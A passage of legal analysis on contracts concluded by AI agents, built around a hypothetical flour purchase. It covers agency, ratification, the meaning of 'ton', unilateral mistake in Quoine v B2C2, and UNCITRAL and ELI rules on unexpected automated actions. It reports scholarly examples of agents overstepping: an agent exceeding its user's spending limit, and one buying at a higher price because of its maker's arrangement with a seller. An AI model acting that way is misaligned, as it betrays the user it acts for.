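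Even then the suppliers could argue apparent authority, and the result could depend on how ordinary the clause was. In *Dye v. Tamko*, described by the American Law Institute (2018), roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. A federal appeals court held that the terms bound the homeowners who had hired them. Buying and opening materials was part of the job, and the terms came with the materials. *Koricic* reached the opposite result on a nursing home form that the son did not have to sign. An indemnity that every customer of a supplier has to accept resembles the shingle terms, while one that the supplier's agent proposed as an extra during bargaining is closer to the nursing home form.

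If the suppliers do have to prove ratification, Hoffman's account of the law seems too favourable to them. The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events", but on Monday morning the company knows only that goods have arrived. The suppliers would rely on section 4.06, which doesn't protect principals who realise that they lack the facts. A company that lets software accept terms 12,000 times in a weekend surely realises that nobody has read them.

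That is a good argument, but it probably isn't enough on Monday. The company knew there were terms it hadn't read, but it had no reason to think its agent had gone beyond its settings. The company's position becomes much weaker once somebody finds the clause. If its lawyers learn of the indemnity on Wednesday and the warehouse keeps accepting deliveries on Thursday, the company is choosing to take the goods on those terms. By then it may have used much of Monday's deliveries and be unable to send them back, so the date it learned of the clause could divide the 12,000 purchases into two groups with different results.

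### When the agent isn't a legal person

So far this section has treated the software as if it were a human buyer, which the Restatement doesn't allow. Under section 1.04, comment e, as Kolt quotes it, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger's textbook (2011) gives the same rule, even for a program that serves as an intermediary.

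Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the comment cites one article that supports it and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Scholars disagree about whether greater autonomy strengthens the case for applying agency law to software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think it does. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful as software becomes more autonomous, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, and the most autonomous systems are the most likely to exceed that authority.

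Taken literally, comment e might even prevent Ana from ratifying what her program did in the Monday example. The American Law Institute's case note concerns a company that sent unlawful text-message advertisements. A plaintiff claimed that five other firms had ratified the messages. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, partly because a firm can't ratify the act of someone who neither was its agent nor claimed to be. If a program can't count as an agent, real or claimed, the same reasoning might apply to Ana's. A court could still reach the same result under ordinary contract law by treating the delivery with its invoice as a fresh offer from the mill, which Ana accepted by using the flour.

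The other side cannot recover damages from an AI agent, and that problem is harder to work around. Under section 6.10, a person who makes a contract for someone else impliedly promises the other side that they have the power to bind that principal, which lawyers call the warranty of authority. If a human buyer without any authority had agreed to $16,000 and Ana had refused the flour, the mill might have resold it at $740 a ton, for $14,800. It could then have recovered the missing $1,200 from the buyer.

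This gap is limited because the warranty matters only when the agent had no power to bind the principal. If Ana gave the agent apparent authority, the mill can claim from her and needs no warranty. If the mill knew of her limit, section 6.10 would give it no claim even against a human agent. If she ratified the deal, the mill has no loss to recover. The missing warranty hurts the mill only when it dealt in good faith with software whose supposed principal had never told or shown the mill that the software could act for them. The mill can largely avoid that by insisting on some sign of authority from Ana before it ships, as a careful seller would with an unknown human buyer.

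### Agency law as a guide for software

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another, as do Desai and Riedl, but their remedies differ. None of them wants courts simply to declare AI agents legal agents.

Desai and Riedl are more useful for the mill because they concentrate on the third party. They argue that the standard account of agents in computer science covers the software and the person whose goals it pursues but leaves out whoever is on the other side of the transaction. Agency law protects that person because nobody would dare to deal with an agent if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones.

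They propose to constrain software agents through the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, since the threat of liability doesn't deter a program. A human agent may conceal who the principal is or exaggerate their own authority, but an interface can reject any order that doesn't state who the principal is and what the agent is authorized to do. In their example, a user called Marla asks an agent for the best record player under $500. The agent finds one for $399 and asks her before buying it. Her bank can email her about any payment above $250, and she can contest the charge if something goes wrong.

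Most of this exists already, and an alert on the day of the deal would have given Ana time to object before the mill loaded the truck. But these arrangements suit purchases from shops better than bargaining. A shop's interface accepts orders in a fixed format, while Ana's agent and the mill's agent wrote to each other in sentences, and their messages had no field for authority unless somebody added one. Contesting a card payment would return the $16,000 to her while the two sides argued, but it wouldn't settle whether she owed the money.

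Kolt is more concerned with the user's side. He discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may advertise. Human agents face the same problem, and the law expects them to infer what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. Ana's instruction wasn't vague about price, but an agent trained this way might well have checked with her before going above $15,000, and might even have asked which ton she meant.

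Kolt doubts that the law's usual methods for controlling agents will work on AI agents. Pay and penalties don't motivate software as they do people, and users can't easily monitor thousands of fast decisions. He proposes new technical and legal ways to make agents' activity visible and divide liability among those who build and use them. Desai and Riedl object that he neglects third parties, and they have a point about the flour deal. Even if Ana monitored her agent better, the mill wouldn't know whether it could rely on the agent's acceptance.

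A more basic objection is that comparing AI agents with human agents is harmful. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, argues that the comparison leads users to expect a loyalty that AI agents can't give. A human agent owes undivided loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user. The developer's instructions override the user's when they conflict over safety. The companies also have their own interests, and can use their terms of service to reduce whatever duties the law might impose. A user who expects "my agent" to be loyal in the way a lawyer or broker is will likely trust it too much.

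Riedl and Desai agree that loyalty is a problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. One seller offers it for $425 and another for $450, and the agent buys at $450 because its maker has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. They conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal, alongside the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kolt likewise accepts that agents from profit-seeking companies don't show single-minded loyalty to their users, and treats this as a reason to impose a duty.

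These replies answer the charge that scholars have mistaken software for people, but they don't remove the danger to users. A standard of loyalty does little for Ana if the vendor's terms exclude it, and neither article shows that vendors will accept it voluntarily. Protecting her would take a rule that terms of service can't waive. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives examples of such rules from human professions, such as California's law on talent agents, which forbids agencies to split their fees with employers.

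The loyalty objection gives Ana a complaint against her vendor, not a defence against the mill, which had no part in choosing her software. Another of the paper's arguments, which does affect the mill, is that the same prompt can produce different actions on different days, so neither users nor the people they deal with can confidently infer what an agent has authority to do. Apparent authority partly avoids this problem because it depends on what Ana showed the mill, not on how consistent her agent is. But whether a belief is reasonable depends on what is commonly known. If sellers learn that AI agents often exceed their limits, a mill that accepts an unusually large order without checking will find it harder to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

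The paper also warns that vendors can make users approve an agent's actions afterward, so that a bad outcome looks like the user's own decision. In the flour deal, such an approval could be a ratification. If the screen showed Ana "20 tons of flour, $16,000" and she approved it, she could hardly complain about the price later. If it showed only a total for forty purchases, the mill would have a much weaker case that she knew what she was accepting.

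## Which meaning counts when the two sides understood the words differently

Suppose a court has found that the messages count as Ana's own and that her $15,000 limit doesn't release her. It still has to decide how much flour she bought, because she meant metric tonnes and the mill's owner meant short tons.

Contract lawyers have two theories about which meaning counts. On the subjective theory, a contract is a meeting of minds. The words mean what the parties meant by them, and people who meant different things haven't agreed. On the objective theory, a party's words mean what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would take them to mean, even if the speaker meant something else.

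English treatise writers of the 1870s favoured the subjective theory. O'Gorman, in *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law*, traces their view to the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who held that a contract requires the parties' wills to agree. The theory is attractive because it makes people owe only what they chose to owe. But *Contract as Exchange* (California Law Review) explains that choosing is essentially internal, while the other party's interest in enforcement depends only on what the chooser said and did.

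Courts need a theory of meaning to decide whether the parties made a contract and what its terms mean. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman distinguishes the question of whether a party is bound from the question "bound to what?" and argues that the objective theory can't answer the second when the words really do support both readings.

### Whether there was a contract

The best-known statement of the objective theory comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs". He imagined a written contract that requires a lecture but gives no date. One party thinks the lecture is due within a week, and the other thinks it is due whenever the lecturer is ready. A court would say it is due within a reasonable time, so the contract binds both parties to a deadline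 neither had in mind.

American law students usually learn the theory from a dispute over a Virginia farm. On 20 December 1952, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant when Lucy bet that Zehmer wouldn't take $50,000 for his 471.6 acres. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later testified that he was bluffing, to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money. He had told his wife it was a joke, but he whispered it so Lucy wouldn't hear.

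The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit, but in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed that decision and required the Zehmers to sell. The appeals judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, since the men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes and Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign too. But they said a secret joke would have made no difference. If a person's words have only one reasonable meaning, an undisclosed intention doesn't matter unless the other party knows about it.

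The judges also found that Lucy himself "did actually believe" the deal was serious and had good grounds to. The next day he arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and the day after that he hired a lawyer to check the title. Hoffman therefore reads the case as requiring that both a reasonable person and the party seeking enforcement take the words as a commitment. If Lucy had known the deal was a joke, he would have lost, however serious the document looked.

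Solan (2007), in *Contract as Agreement*, goes further and argues that contract law is basically subjective. Courts enforce a deal when both sides think they have one, even if an outsider wouldn't have noticed a promise, and they don't enforce one when neither side thinks so, even if an outsider would have seen a promise. A purely objective theory gets both cases wrong. An objective test is needed only for people in Zehmer's position, who didn't mean to commit themselves but led someone else reasonably to believe they had.

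Solan offers two reasons for holding such people to their words. People mostly use words in the ordinary way, so the ordinary meaning is good evidence of what a speaker intended. The rule also protects listeners who rely on what they were told. If the rule exists to protect that reliance, Solan argues, a listener who hasn't yet relied on an accidental promise may not deserve the full profit from the bargain. If Ana had accidentally ordered flour and phoned the mill to correct the mistake before anyone loaded a truck, his approach could reduce what she owed.

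Ana wanted flour, the mill wanted to sell it, and their agents' messages look like a sale. Ana disputes only the meaning of one word, so her complaint is different from Zehmer's.

### Twenty tons under section 201

For disputes over meaning, American lawyers often start with section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the section. If the parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. If they attached different meanings, one party's meaning governs when that party didn't know the other's meaning but the other knew theirs. It also governs when that party had no reason to know the other's meaning but the other had reason to know theirs. Otherwise neither party is bound by the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

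If both sides understood a word the same way, that meaning binds them, even if no dictionary supports it. Suppose Ana and the mill's owner had once worked at a depot where everyone called a 950 kg bulk bag "a ton", and both meant that bag in their deal. The mill would owe her 20 such bags. In every row of the table below except the first, Ana means metric tonnes and the mill's owner means short tons.

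| What the two sides meant or knew when the agents agreed | Meaning that governs | Flour owed |
|---|---|---|
| Both meant the 950 kg bag | The bag | 19,000 kg |
| Only the mill knew of the mismatch | Metric tonnes | 20,000 kg |
| Only Ana knew of the mismatch | Short tons | About 18,144 kg |
| Neither knew, but the mill alone had reason to know | Metric tonnes | 20,000 kg |
| Neither knew, but Ana alone had reason to know | Short tons | About 18,144 kg |
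| Neither knew or had reason to know | Neither | Possibly no contract |
| Both knew, or neither knew but both had reason to | Neither | Possibly no contract |

If one side knew what the other meant, and the other was merely careless in not learning of the difference, the careless side's meaning counts. So if the mill knew that Ana meant tonnes, her meaning counts even if she could have learned the mill's unit from its price list. That seems fair, since the mill could have cleared up the confusion with one message and chose not to.

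Honest parties who notice a mismatch usually mention it, so most disputes will be about who had *reason* to know. Under Section 202, courts look to the circumstances, including how people generally use a word, how the trade uses it and how the parties have dealt with each other before. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that the trade treats 49.5% as equivalent, so scraps with that much protein satisfy the contract.

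Ana's location matters a lot because "ton" ordinarily means the short ton in the United States. If her bakeries are in Ohio, she had reason to know what an American mill would mean. She would have a stronger case if the mill had filled six earlier orders for "tons" with metric tonnes, because its owner could then hardly claim not to know what she wanted.

Extra clues can also make the result worse. Suppose the bakeries are in Ohio, but Ana's agent mentioned that they weigh everything in kilograms. Ana had reason to know the mill's meaning from American usage, and the mill had reason to know hers from the remark. Taken literally, section 201 then leaves them without an agreed unit. A court that wanted to save the deal would have to find one of the clues too weak to count.

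### Two ships called Peerless

The best-known case in which neither side's meaning prevailed is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by England's Court of Exchequer in 1864. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused to pay.

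The seller's lawyer argued that any ship called Peerless would do, and that an intention didn't count "unless stated at the time of the contract". The chief judge, Pollock, answered that a person who buys goods in one warehouse doesn't have to accept similar goods from another. Mellish, for the buyers, said the contract looked clear until it emerged that two ships were called Peerless. He argued that his clients could then show that each side had meant a different ship, so there had been no agreement.

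The judges stopped Mellish there and gave judgment for the buyers without giving reasons. They were ruling only on whether the buyers' defence was good in law if their account of the facts was true, so no jury had decided which ship each side meant. Later lawyers have had to infer the principle from Mellish's argument and the judges' remarks.

Holmes didn't want the case to depend on private intentions. O'Gorman quotes his explanation that the parties had "each said a different thing", because the name belonged to two ships. If there had been only one Peerless, a buyer thinking of some other ship would still have had to take the cotton. This explanation is ingenious but strained, because both sides said "Peerless", and the only way to find that they said different things is to ask which ship each meant. Holmes allowed that a person who knows how the other side understands a word may be held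 to that understanding, which is close to the rule in section 201.

Like "Peerless," "ton" can name two things. But nothing in the report of the case suggests that one Peerless was the more usual one, while a country or a trade often has a usual ton. Ana's dispute therefore ends like *Raffles* only if the evidence favors neither meaning. If the truck hasn't left the mill, that result is tolerable, since the mill keeps its flour and Ana keeps her money. If she has already baked with the flour, the court needs another basis for deciding what she owes.

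### Intent first, then the reasonable person

If Ana's bakeries were in Spain and the mill in Kansas, the sale would probably come under the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a treaty on sales between businesses in different countries. Under Article 8, a court reads a party's statement as that party meant it if the other side "knew or could not have been unaware" of the meaning. Otherwise, the court reads it as a reasonable person of the same kind as the other party would have understood it in the same circumstances.

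The intent test comes first but seldom decides the case. UNCITRAL (2016) reports in its digest of court decisions on Article 8 that a party who relies on its own intent must prove that the other side was aware of it, and that a secret intent is irrelevant. One court expected the reasonable-person test to decide most cases. According to an arbitral tribunal, the intent test works only if the parties know each other well or the statement was clear and easily understood. Neither condition is met here, because Ana has never dealt with the mill and "20 tons" wasn't clear.

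The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, work similarly. Under Article 4.1, a court looks for the parties' common intention and, if it can't find one, asks what reasonable persons of the same kind as the parties would have understood. UNIDROIT's commentary gives an example much like the flour deal. Two firms agree on a cargo of oil at $80 a barrel, but one means a barrel of 42 standard gallons and the other a barrel of 36 Imperial gallons. The 42-gallon barrel prevails because the international oil trade uses it. In another example, a Canadian manufacturer has always quoted an American retailer prices in Canadian dollars. If it then makes a new offer in "dollars", the word still means Canadian dollars.

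Section 201 allows for the possibility that neither meaning binds, whereas these texts direct the court to the meaning a reasonable person would have understood. That test may not settle the matter. Say the mill's agent wrote "20 tons at $800" and Ana's agent replied "Agreed, 20 tons". Under Article 8, each statement means what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would take it to mean. A reasonable Spanish baker would take the mill's offer to mean metric tonnes, and a reasonable Kansas miller would take Ana's acceptance to mean short tons. The offer and the acceptance then don't match, which leaves the parties in the same position as those in the case of the two ships.

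Article 4.1 avoids this by interpreting the contract as a whole. But "reasonable persons of the same kind as the parties" doesn't identify anyone when one party is a Spanish baker and the other a Kansas miller. UNIDROIT could resolve the oil example because the oil trade had a customary measure for a barrel. Ana and the mill would need a similar custom in the cross-border flour trade, or a history of orders between them.

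### Four kinds of objectivity

Courts that call themselves objective can still disagree about what to look at. Cohen's March 2026 paper, *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, identifies four objective theories in contract law. Each is the main one in different doctrines and treats a different kind of conduct as the fault.

They can give Ana different answers on the same facts. In the earlier version, her bakeries are in Ohio and her agent mentions kilograms early in the negotiation. The two agents then sign a one-line order that reads "20 tons of flour at $800 a ton".

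Under the traditional theory, which Cohen calls "objective as manifested," meaning depends on what the speaker conveyed to the other side and how the other side reasonably understood it. The remark about kilograms counts because it reached the mill. This theory gives Ana her best chance of getting metric tonnes, although the mill can reply that many American businesses weigh ingredients in kilograms and still buy flour by the short ton.

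Under the "objective as written" theory, the signed order is the best evidence of what the parties intended. A court that considers only the order would probably give "ton" its ordinary American meaning, so Ana would get 18,144 kg. Cohen explains that, under this theory, the fault lies with whoever failed to put their interests in writing or to read what the other side wrote. This is a little unfair to Ana, since the mill didn't write down which ton it meant either.

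Under the "objective as average" approach, the court applies an outside standard, such as the usage of the trade. If Ohio mills and bakeries normally mean short tons when they say "tons", the order is for short tons. Ana is at fault for raising an unusual habit after the fact, or for not learning what everyone else meant.

Under "objective as evidentiary", a court admits all evidence of intent except the parties' own testimony. Ana could produce her recipes, her past orders and the instruction she typed to her agent, none of which the mill ever saw. But the mill's loading records would show just as convincingly that it meant short tons, so the court would be no closer to a decision. Cohen finds this theory mostly in defences such as mistake and misrepresentation, where the court also looks for signs that one side took unfair advantage of the other.

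The doctrine that applies determines which theory a judge uses, and sometimes that doctrine is unsettled. American courts have disagreed, for example, over whether the CISG lets them exclude evidence of earlier negotiations once the parties have signed a final document. UNCITRAL's digest describes one court that kept the usual American rule against such evidence and others that rejected it. In the Ohio version of Ana's order, a ruling on this question would decide whether the remark about kilograms counts at all.

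### When both speakers are AI agents

All these rules refer to what "the parties" meant or understood. Under section 201, the relevant time is when they made the agreement, and neither Ana nor the mill's owner was reading the messages then.

This isn't a serious difficulty for the tons. Ana meant metric tonnes when she wrote her instruction, the owner meant short tons when setting up the mill's agent, and neither had changed their mind by the time the agents agreed, so a court can compare the two meanings.

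It can't do that with a term the agents invented. Imagine they also agreed that Ana's order would get "priority milling", a phrase neither principal had ever used. A lawyer could ask a human negotiator what she had understood by it. Hoffman doubts that the question works for an AI agent, which composes a new answer, possibly a different one each time, instead of recalling its earlier understanding.

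Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this needn't stop a court. Legal intent was never simply a report on someone's inner state, they say, and courts routinely infer it or impute it. That shows a court may assign Ana a meaning for "priority milling", but not which one. The court still needs a standard, and the obvious candidate is what a reasonable recipient would have understood. The outcome would resemble Holmes's lecture contract, where the court's reading bound two people who had never thought of it. (Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, questions whether words produced without a mind mean anything in the first place.)

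The second part of the test in *Lucy* has the same problem as apparent authority, because the mill's owner had no belief about an order they hadn't seen. Here the owner's general belief that orders taken by the mill's agent are real should be enough. Otherwise, no business could enforce a sale its software made overnight.

The reasonable recipient could be an ordinary person, a trader or a model. An ordinary person is a poor choice for a flour contract because they may not know how mills sell flour. The CISG and the UNIDROIT Principles both point to a trader. Article 8 of the CISG refers to a person "of the same kind as the other party", and the other party is the mill, not its software. UNIDROIT's commentary describes this person as having the same linguistic knowledge, technical skill and business experience as the parties.

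The case for using a model's reading is that models wrote and read the messages and are good at reading contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

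Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured, and the rest from the wording of the contract. The models' accuracy was nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual. That was still better than any group of humans.

These results are impressive, but the flour dispute is a different task. Each hidden term had a correct answer, because the parties had agreed on it and signed it. Ana and the mill never agreed on a unit, so there is no agreed meaning to recover. Their agents also left only a few lines of text instead of a full contract. A model's answer about "20 tons" would mainly reflect what "ton" usually means in such deals, which is Cohen's average theory. That is useful evidence of trade usage, and Arbel and Hoffman propose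 using model predictions in roughly this way, as evidence that the other side can contest. They also suggest that parties could use a "Choice of Model" clause to agree in advance on which model to consult.

Treating the model as the reasonable recipient would be a mistake unless the parties had agreed to it. Suppose both agents run on a model that tends to read "ton" as a metric tonne, because much of its training text comes from countries that use the metric system, while everyone in the Ohio flour trade means a short ton. The mill would then owe 20,000 kg because of a reading its owner had no practical way to discover, and the next version of the model might read the word differently. Traders, by contrast, can be expected to learn what other traders mean by a word.

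The best choice is therefore a reasonable trader who has received every message that reached the software, the same as for apparent authority. This trader knows what "ton" usually means and has also read the remark about kilograms. It is harder to decide whether the mill actually *knew* of Ana's mistake when only its software had read that remark.

Even this reader sometimes has no basis for choosing between two meanings. Hoffman worries that *Raffles*, which teachers treat as a freak case, could become ordinary in some forms of trade between AI agents, because agents may close a single deal overnight with no past dealings or shared usage to settle what a term means. Flour is relatively safe from this problem because people have long sold it by weight, but a phrase like "priority milling" is riskier. If that phrase was essential to the deal and no trader would recognise it, a court would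 have to supply a reasonable term, as section 204 of the Restatement allows, or decide that the agreement was too indefinite to enforce.

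## Mistakes, and what the other side knew or should have known

The objective theory protects people who take words at face value. If the mill's owner knows that Ana means metric tonnes, says nothing and loads short tons, the owner never took her words at face value and has no reliance to protect. Under Section 201, Ana's meaning binds in that case, and other objective rules have a similar limit.

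Common-law courts usually treat this as unilateral mistake, meaning only one party is mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), one of the first decisions to apply the doctrine to deals between programs, describes two versions of it. If the other party actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void from the start. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as actual knowledge. If the other party didn't know but should have, the mistaken party has to rely on equity, a body of judge-made rules that softens the common law. It must also prove unconscionable conduct, and the contract is only voidable, meaning it stands unless the mistaken party gets a court to set it aside.

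At common law the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. The judges took this from an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer, whose manager had seen a sample, bought oats from a farmer. The trainer wanted old oats and these were new. The farmer could keep quiet even if he knew that the trainer believed the oats were old. He would lose only if he knew that the trainer understood him to be *promising* old oats. In a 2008 case, one side used the wrong unloading date to calculate the settlement of a claim over a ship's delay. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement held because the date wasn't one of its terms.

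So the mill can sell Ana the flour even if it knows she is wildly overestimating how much bread she will sell, but not if it knows she takes "20 tons" as a promise of 20,000 kg.

### Thirteen trades in one night

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, so it kept placing offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program set its prices using data from other exchanges.

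On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to that program. The program lost its outside data and stopped placing new orders for trades between Bitcoin and Ether. No alert went out because the alert setting was off. Over the next six days, users' trades used up the remaining orders.

B2C2, an English trading firm, also used software on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed the software, which needed a starting price even when the exchange had no orders to show. He gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 bitcoins.

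On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty list of orders that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the ether's market value of about 12 bitcoins.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in Quoine's terms that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine answered that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price.

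### What the programmer knew

Four of the five judges sided with B2C2. They thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, which wasn't a mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as designed and arrived at a price of about 10 bitcoins.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. But two academics quoted in the judgment pointed out that if this were enough to decide the issue, anyone could avoid the law of mistake by trading through software.

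The judges' solution depends on B2C2's program being deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). Such a program does only what its programmer set it up to do, so the judges worked backwards from the trades to Boonen's state of mind. They considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept an offer at the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake.

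The relevant period runs from when the software was programmed until the contract was made. If Boonen had discovered on 18 April that the exchange was failing and left his software running to take advantage, that would have counted against B2C2, but he had not. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and chosen it mainly to keep the software working. He considered trades at that price unlikely and gave little thought to what might cause them.

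Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority called this artificial. The traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a trade before it became final, and the majority saw no reason to let them review it afterwards.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the mistake wasn't about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the rules of equity. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. Boonen himself had thought there was a breakdown, and at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had set this email aside because he wrote it after the trades.

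Mance's main objection was that the majority's test leaves out the evidence that normally reveals a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market can see the slip. Boonen wrote his program long before the trades, so he could not see any such slip at the time. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would have lost only if he had believed in advance that *every* trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought that people who use them accept some risks, but not the risk of being bound by an obvious breakdown.

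The majority have a fair point about certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoins it got from them. Nobody argued that this prevented the reversal, and Mance would have protected innocent buyers, but in a fast market most of what was traded may be resold before anyone can reverse the trade.

That problem is much smaller for flour, which stays in a truck until someone unloads it, so Mance's approach suits Ana's kind of deal better than the trading that led to the case.

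### An offer that nobody programmed

Boonen typed the number 10, but nobody typed "20 tons at $800" into the mill's agent. Like Ana, the mill's owner uses software that other companies built. The owner entered only a product list and perhaps a minimum price. We can't usefully ask whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept this offer, because no programmer had this offer in mind.

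The majority confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, but that label is a poor way to sort AI agents. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, calls a neural network non-deterministic if it keeps learning after its release. A network that has stopped learning counts as deterministic, since in theory it gives the same output for the same input. Many language models don't change while people use them, so on this definition the mill's agent could be deterministic once its operator turns off the randomness in its word choice.

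Even if a language model always gave the same reply, the majority's reasoning wouldn't fit. The judges could work backwards from B2C2's trades because a person had chosen the price, whereas no one may have chosen the model's reply. Tan worries that firms will use the unpredictability of their systems to escape the law of mistake, but they would have much the same excuse with a perfectly repeatable model.

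Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, proposes considering what the contracting party knew as well as what the programmer knew. A court wouldn't judge a client's intentions only by what the lawyer who drafted the contract was thinking, and a firm that buys software off the shelf may know things that the distant developer doesn't. The firm may even have chosen the program because it exploits other people's errors. The Singapore judges were less narrow than this criticism suggests, since they also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. But Boonen was both the programmer and the person running it, so they never had to separate the two roles.

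Asking what the user knew would catch a mill that chose its agent because the vendor advertised how well the agent profits from confused buyers. But most mill owners will have chosen theirs because it was cheap and answered customers at night. They know nothing about any particular buyer's mistake, so a test based only on what people knew would again fail to catch them.

### Flour at $8 a ton

Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a different approach, which doesn't depend on finding the programmer. If an automated system does something on one party's behalf, the other party can't rely on it when two things are true:

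- The party whose system it was could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

The parties can agree otherwise, and a country can adopt the rest of the Model Law without this article. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some drafters thought that existing law was good enough and that a special rule might interfere with it.

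Suppose the mill normally charges $800 a ton, and one night its agent offers Ana's agent 20 tons at $8 a ton. Ana's agent accepts at once, for a total of $160.

The mill could not reasonably have expected this. Under the guide to the Model Law, the court looks at what a party in the mill's position could have foreseen at the time, given the type of deal, the custom of the trade and any past dealings. None of these would have led the mill to expect a sale at a hundredth of the flour's price. Ana should also have known that the offer was a mistake, because she runs bakeries and knows roughly what flour costs. She therefore can't hold the mill to $8. She doesn't have to pay $800 either, since Article 8 only stops her from relying on the offer and doesn't set another price.

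If the agent had offered $720, the deal would stand. Sellers often give a 10% discount, so the mill could have expected it and Ana would have had no reason to be suspicious. At $400, the answer would depend on details such as whether the flour was close to its expiry date.

A careless mill can lose the protection of Article 8. Suppose its agent had made two offers at $8 the week before and the owner had left it running. The mill could then reasonably have expected a third, so Article 8 wouldn't help, however obvious the error was to Ana. The mill might still win under the ordinary law of mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place. Price is a term, so if Ana read the offer and knew the price was a mistake, the contract would be void under the Singapore rule even though the mill had been careless.

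The outcome is less clear if Ana was asleep. Article 8 covers what she *should* have known, but UNCITRAL doesn't specify whether a reasonable person in her position is assumed to have read messages that only her software received. As with apparent authority, that person should be assumed to have read them. Otherwise, Ana could keep the $8 flour by never looking at her agent's deals.

Article 8 doesn't help Ana in the original flour deal. She may not have expected her agent to spend $16,000, but the mill had no way to know that. She did expect her agent to order "20 tons". She and the mill disagree about what those words mean, and Article 8 doesn't address disagreements about meaning.

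### Agreeing in advance on what is unexpected

Legislatures may take years to adopt rules like these, so the European Law Institute, a body of European lawyers and academics, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can put into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft (version 7, dated 28 May) that the institute's governing bodies hadn't approved.

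The terms are meant for two firms that trade regularly, or for the rules of an online marketplace. They include three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose Ana and the mill have joined a marketplace whose rules let agents trade flour at $600 to $1,000 a ton. Ana again gives her agent a private limit of $15,000.

| An action is unexpected if | The mill's agent offers $8 a ton | Ana's agent agrees to pay $16,000 |
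|---|---|---|
| It falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected | Not unexpected, since $800 a ton is within the range |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected it | Unexpected | Probably not unexpected, since $800 is an ordinary price |
| It departs from parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected if the mill had set a higher minimum | Arguably unexpected, because of Ana's limit |

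The result in the bottom right-hand corner should worry sellers, because Ana could argue that her limit makes the purchase unexpected even though the mill never saw it. The mill could reply that a private limit isn't a parameter set "in accordance with this contract", but the draft doesn't clearly exclude private limits. A marketplace that wants its users to be able to trust each other's offers should choose one of the other two definitions.

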